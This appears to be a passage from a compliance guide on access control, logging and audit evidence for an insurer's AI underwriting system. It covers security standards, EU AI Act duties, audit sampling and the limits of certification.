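| HIPAA Security Rule (45 CFR) | 164.312(a)(1) and (a)(2)(i): admit only authorised people and programs, and give each user a unique identifier | 164.312(b): record and examine activity; 164.308(a)(1)(ii)(D): review the records regularly | The US health department |
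| SOC 2 | CC6.1 to CC6.3: restrict access, authorise users before giving them credentials, and remove access they no longer need | CC7.2: monitor systems for anomalies | An independent accounting firm |
| ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | Annex A, 5.15 to 5.18, 8.2, 8.3 and 8.5: manage identities, access rights and logins | Annex A, 8.15 and 8.16: produce, protect and analyse logs, and monitor for anomalies | A certification body |
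| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | No separate control for access to models | Annex A.6.2.8: decide when to log events, at least while the system is in use | A certification body |
| NIST SP 800-53, Revision 5 | AC-2, AC-3 and AC-6: manage accounts, enforce permissions and apply least privilege | AU-2, AU-3, AU-6 and AU-12: choose, record and review events | Assessors for US federal agencies and their contractors |

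In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls. ISO/IEC 27001 is the main international standard for managing information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 applies a similar approach to managing AI. A company can leave out a control from the annex of ISO/IEC 27001 if it justifies the decision in its Statement of Applicability, so a customer who relies on a certificate should ask for that document too.

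None of these clauses expressly requires a company to log every prompt. Most let the company choose what to record, though an auditor may dispute its choice. NIST's AU-3 is the most helpful because it requires each entry to establish what happened, when and where, its source and outcome, and the people or systems involved. The insurer's combined record of a call already contains all of this.

To meet HIPAA's requirement for a unique identifier, the insurer has to rely on its application's record of which underwriter made each request.

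NIST also plans to adapt SP 800-53 to AI. In August 2025 it proposed "overlays", each of which selects existing controls and explains how to apply them to a particular use. The proposal covers generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and the work of AI developers. Until NIST finishes the overlays the insurer needs, the insurer can start with the ordinary controls for accounts and audit records, which are specific enough for that purpose.

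### The AI Act's logging duties and their new dates

Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them and came into force on 27 July, six days before that deadline. The new Article 113 sets two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance.
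- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

The insurer's date is therefore 2 December 2027. According to the regulation's preamble, the delay occurred because standards were late and some member states were late in setting up their authorities. The regulation did not change the wording of Articles 12, 15 and 26.

Under the amended Article 111(2), a private company's system that is in use before these rules take effect for it is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The insurer could rely on this exception if it puts its underwriting application into service in 2026 and never changes the design. But the insurer regularly changes its models, instructions and search index, and its change history would then be evidence of whether the rules apply. Planning for December 2027 is safer because the article leaves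 unclear which of these changes are significant.

Article 12 covers what a system must be able to record. According to the European Commission, the system's logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, follow the system after its release, and monitor its operation. Article 12 lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a crowd, including the start and end of each use, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The insurer doesn't have to follow that list, but it would be sensible to also log which underwriter checked a summary before setting a price.

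The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* can guide the insurer's other choices, because it connects the purposes in Article 12 to ordinary engineering records. A log of inference calls serves all of those purposes. Identifiers for data versions and training runs let an investigator trace an unwanted result back to the training data. These identifiers matter for the open-weight model that the insurer trains on its own documents, because a log of calls alone wouldn't show which data the model was trained on.

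Article 15 is less specific about access. Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorised outsiders who exploit their weaknesses to alter their use, outputs or performance (European Commission, *Article 15*). The protection must suit the circumstances and the risks. The article mentions poisoned training data and misleading inputs but doesn't prescribe keys, roles or multi-factor login. The EU's Joint Research Centre (2023) concluded from the draft Act that companies could meet the cybersecurity requirement partly with measures outside the model, though perhaps not for every new kind of AI. Giving the underwriting application narrow permissions is one such measure, because it limits the harm from prompt injection.

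Article 26 covers deployers such as the insurer. The European Commission lists several duties that need their own evidence:

- **26(2).** The deployer assigns oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
- **26(5).** It monitors the system, and suspends it and informs the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that normal use presents a serious enough risk.
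- **26(6).** It keeps the automatic logs under its control, for at least six months in most cases.
- **26(11).** It tells people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them.

A financial institution can meet the general monitoring duty in Article 26(5) by following the governance rules in EU financial services law, so the insurer should be able to use one set of evidence for both if its lawyers confirm that those rules apply. The insurer also needs a fundamental rights impact assessment before it uses a high-risk system to set insurance prices, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary on the Act. Since the July amendment, this assessment can refer to the insurer's existing data protection assessment instead of repeating it.

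The insurer may also count as the system's provider. Providers of insurance pricing systems assess their own compliance, so the first outsider to read the evidence may be an official investigating a complaint. The amended Article 25(4) also requires the provider to have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and technical access it needs from them. The article exempts free and open-source tools such as vLLM, but not general-purpose AI models. This could be awkward for an insurer using an open-weight model, since it may have downloaded the weights without speaking to the developer.

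### The unfinished logging standards

Under the Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers. No such standard for logging is finished yet.

ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging events in AI systems, and prEN 18229-1, a European one written for the AI Act, are both still in draft. Smith (2026) reported in June, in *Two standards, one architecture*, that the international standard had reached its final draft. In May, the European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote.

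The international text seems closer to completion. The German standards body's project page, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, already lists it with a 2026 number but still marks the European adoption as a final draft. A catalogue entry for an earlier draft of that adoption, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), gives a publication date of 14 June 2027. Companies would then have less than six months before the duties start, and publication alone doesn't create the presumption.

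Quality management is further along. The Act requires providers to have a documented quality management system but doesn't set out the details, which EN 18286 is meant to supply (Lagonsin, 2026, *BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems*). The European Commission announced on 19 October that the Official Journal had cited this standard, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026). The standard can help the insurer show that it manages changes properly, but doesn't replace a standard for what its logs should contain.

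ISO/IEC 42001 also became a European standard this year, but the sales listing for its Irish edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2026), states that only standards cited in the Official Journal give a presumption of conformity. A vendor who offers an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof of compliance with the AI Act is therefore claiming too much.

Outsiders have trouble following this work. In November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards organisations develop these rules. For now, the insurer could build its log around the purposes in Article 12 and the fields in AU-3, and leave room to add a few fields when the standards appear.

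### One day or six months

SOC 2 has two types of report. In a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on one date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months, which can reveal failures that a check on a single day would miss.

The report-test account had access on three of the 181 days. An auditor who inspected the settings on one random day would have had a 1.7% chance of seeing it. Checking on six random days would have raised the chance to about 10%. A complete change history is better evidence than many exports because it shows the account regardless of when the auditor checks.

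An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate usually lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year in between. The certification body checks that the company has a working system for managing security. It samples individual controls but doesn't promise that each one worked every day, so a hospital that wants that assurance should ask the insurer for a Type 2 report or for the underlying evidence.

### What a sample of 25 can miss

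Auditors often can't read every record, so they take a sample. Suppose 5% of the insurer's access grants had no approval. Each random pick has a 95% chance of landing on an approved grant, so the chance that 25 picks all do so is

0.95^25 ≈ 0.28

The auditor would find nothing wrong about 28% of the time. Larger samples help, but rare failures remain hard to find. These figures assume a list of grants much longer than the sample:

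| Grants in the sample | Chance of missing every failure if 5% are unapproved | Chance if 1% are unapproved |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 28% | 78% |
| 59 | 5% | 55% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |
| 299 | Almost zero | 5% |

Finding no unapproved grants in a sample of 25 access grants is weak evidence of a low failure rate. Even if 11% of all grants were unapproved, about one such sample in twenty would contain none.

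The calculation also treats all grants alike, although one unapproved administrator can do more harm than twenty unapproved developers with access to a test project. The auditor should check every administrative grant and a random sample of the rest, drawn from a list that covers the whole period. The auditor should choose the sample, because an employee who picks 25 examples will tend to pick ones with tidy paperwork.

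A program can instead compare every grant with the approvals. If the insurer made 400 grants in six months, the program needs only seconds to check them all, and it can repeat the check each night. It would have found report-test on the first night, when the account had been active for less than a day. But it has weaknesses that a person reading 25 grants might not have:

- It accepts a careless approval. A manager who approves forty requests in one minute leaves forty valid entries.
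- It sees only recorded grants. A federation rule with a loose wildcard is one approved grant, but it may admit dozens of programs that nobody considered.
- It can't check accounts that nobody connected to it. An old cloud account could have a hundred unapproved users and not appear in the results.
- It repeats its own mistakes. If the program accepts any ticket number as an approval, it will accept an invented one 400 times out of 400.

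The insurer can use both methods. The program checks every grant, and a person reads 25 of those that passed, looking for careless approvals and errors in the program. Once a month, someone can also create an unapproved grant in a test account and see whether the program reports it. If it does, the auditor has a reason to trust the program's results when it finds no unapproved grants.

### What a provider's audit report leaves to the customer

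Model providers and cloud companies commonly give customers a SOC 2 report, which covers the provider's systems. The provider's auditor may test whether the service rejects a revoked key, but can't know whether a customer revoked the key of an employee who left.

These reports usually list "complementary user entity controls", which are things the customer must do for the provider's controls to achieve their purpose. The wording varies, but a typical list includes the duties below.

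| The customer's duty | The insurer's evidence |
|---|---|
| Approve users and remove them promptly | Grants matched with approvals, and departures matched with removals |
| Protect keys and passwords, and use multi-factor login | An export of key ages and login settings |
| Give each user suitable permissions | Exported policies and a record of regular reviews |
| Switch on the available logs and review them | Log test results and the reviewers' notes |
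| Report a suspected theft to the provider | The incident record, with the time of the report |
| Decide what data to send and how long the provider keeps it | Approved retention settings and their change history |

An employee at the insurer should go through the list when each new report arrives and write down who performs each duty. Otherwise the insurer may file the report as proof of security without performing the duties the auditor's opinion depends on.

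The employee should also check which services and dates the report covers. It may exclude a new endpoint or feature even when it covers the rest of the service. It may also exclude the provider's own suppliers, such as the cloud company that hosts a developer's models, in which case the insurer needs the supplier's report as well. OpenAI's audit log began losing events in November 2025, so a report on the year that ended in September 2025 couldn't have included this fault. Providers often cover the months since the last audit with a "bridge letter", but this is the provider's own statement, which no auditor has tested.

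The insurer has no provider's report for the model it runs on its own servers, so it has to produce the evidence for every layer itself.

### Evidence that fails

| Evidence | Why it fails | What would work |
|---|---|---|
| An undated screenshot of a permissions page | It could come from any day or any account | An export with the time, account and command, or a live demonstration |
| A log that starts on 1 March for an audit from 1 January | It leaves out 59 of the 181 days | Another record of those days, or an audit period that starts in March |
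| A policy approved in July for an audit that ended in June | It didn't exist during the period | The version in force at the time |
| A refused call with an expired key | It tests the key, not the permission | A refusal with a valid key, plus a successful call by an approved account |
| A list of "all users" that an administrator typed into a spreadsheet | The administrator may have left someone out | An export that the auditor watches or repeats |

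An auditor can sometimes fill a gap in a log from other sources. For the missing months of January and February, AWS's record of management events might show which accounts called Bedrock's runtime endpoint, if the insurer stored those events or AWS still has them. If nothing covers the gap, the insurer should disclose it.

IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* adds examples of inadequate evidence that looks more credible. It uses the old August 2026 deadline, but the advice still applies. Companies offer an organisation chart as proof of human oversight, when they need a named reviewer with the authority to act, a defined trigger for stepping in, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. Many also have a general retention policy but can't show that it covers a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. The insurer can practise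 retrieval by asking an employee to find the log of one six-month-old call and timing the search.

Giving an authority bad evidence can be worse than giving it none, because Article 99(5) of the AI Act penalises companies that supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. The fine can reach €7.5 million or 1% of the company's worldwide turnover. For a large company, the limit is the higher of the two.

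### Whether certification prevents breaches

Many security engineers complain that compliance rewards paperwork, and research partly supports them. A company can spend months writing policies and collecting screenshots, then pass its audit while an old key remains in a public repository.

For *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2019), Rahaman, Wang and Yao built a test online shop with known security flaws and had six commercial scanning services examine it. None of the services fully followed the card industry's scanning rules, and some certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. The researchers also checked 1,203 real online shops and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have made them fail.

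Certificates can also attract untrustworthy companies. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, found that websites with a seal from the privacy certifier TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. A dishonest site has more to gain from a seal, and this one was easy to get. A competing certifier with stricter requirements did somewhat better, which suggests that the quality of the checking matters.

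In *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, Kwon and Johnson (2018) compared breaches at US hospitals that had declared they met a federal standard for electronic health records, which included a security risk analysis, with breaches at similar hospitals that hadn't. The declaring hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders at first but no further improvement the next year. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose at first and fell later. Kwon and Johnson found no connection between declaring and malicious breaches by insiders.

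These results are mixed, and none of the studies measured SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 or access to AI models. Comparisons of certified and uncertified companies are also hard to interpret, because companies that seek certificates may already have been more careful, or may hold more valuable data and attract more attacks. Better logs can also raise the number of reported breaches, because the company notices more of them. A certificate is probably best read as a sign that somebody checked some controls, and its value depends on which controls they checked and how.

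Collecting compliance evidence sometimes reveals security failures. Nobody at the insurer knew about the report-test account until someone compared the access log with the list of approved accounts. The same comparison could have exposed a thief's account. An outside deadline also gets a busy team to do dull jobs it might otherwise put off for years, such as removing former employees' keys.

The insurer can limit the evidence it collects by asking whether it could have produced each item with the control switched off. It could easily have produced a signed policy or an organisation chart that way, but it would have had to forge six months of refused test calls with matching entries in AWS's log. The insurer can stop collecting any item it could have produced without the control, unless a rule, contract or auditor requires it.
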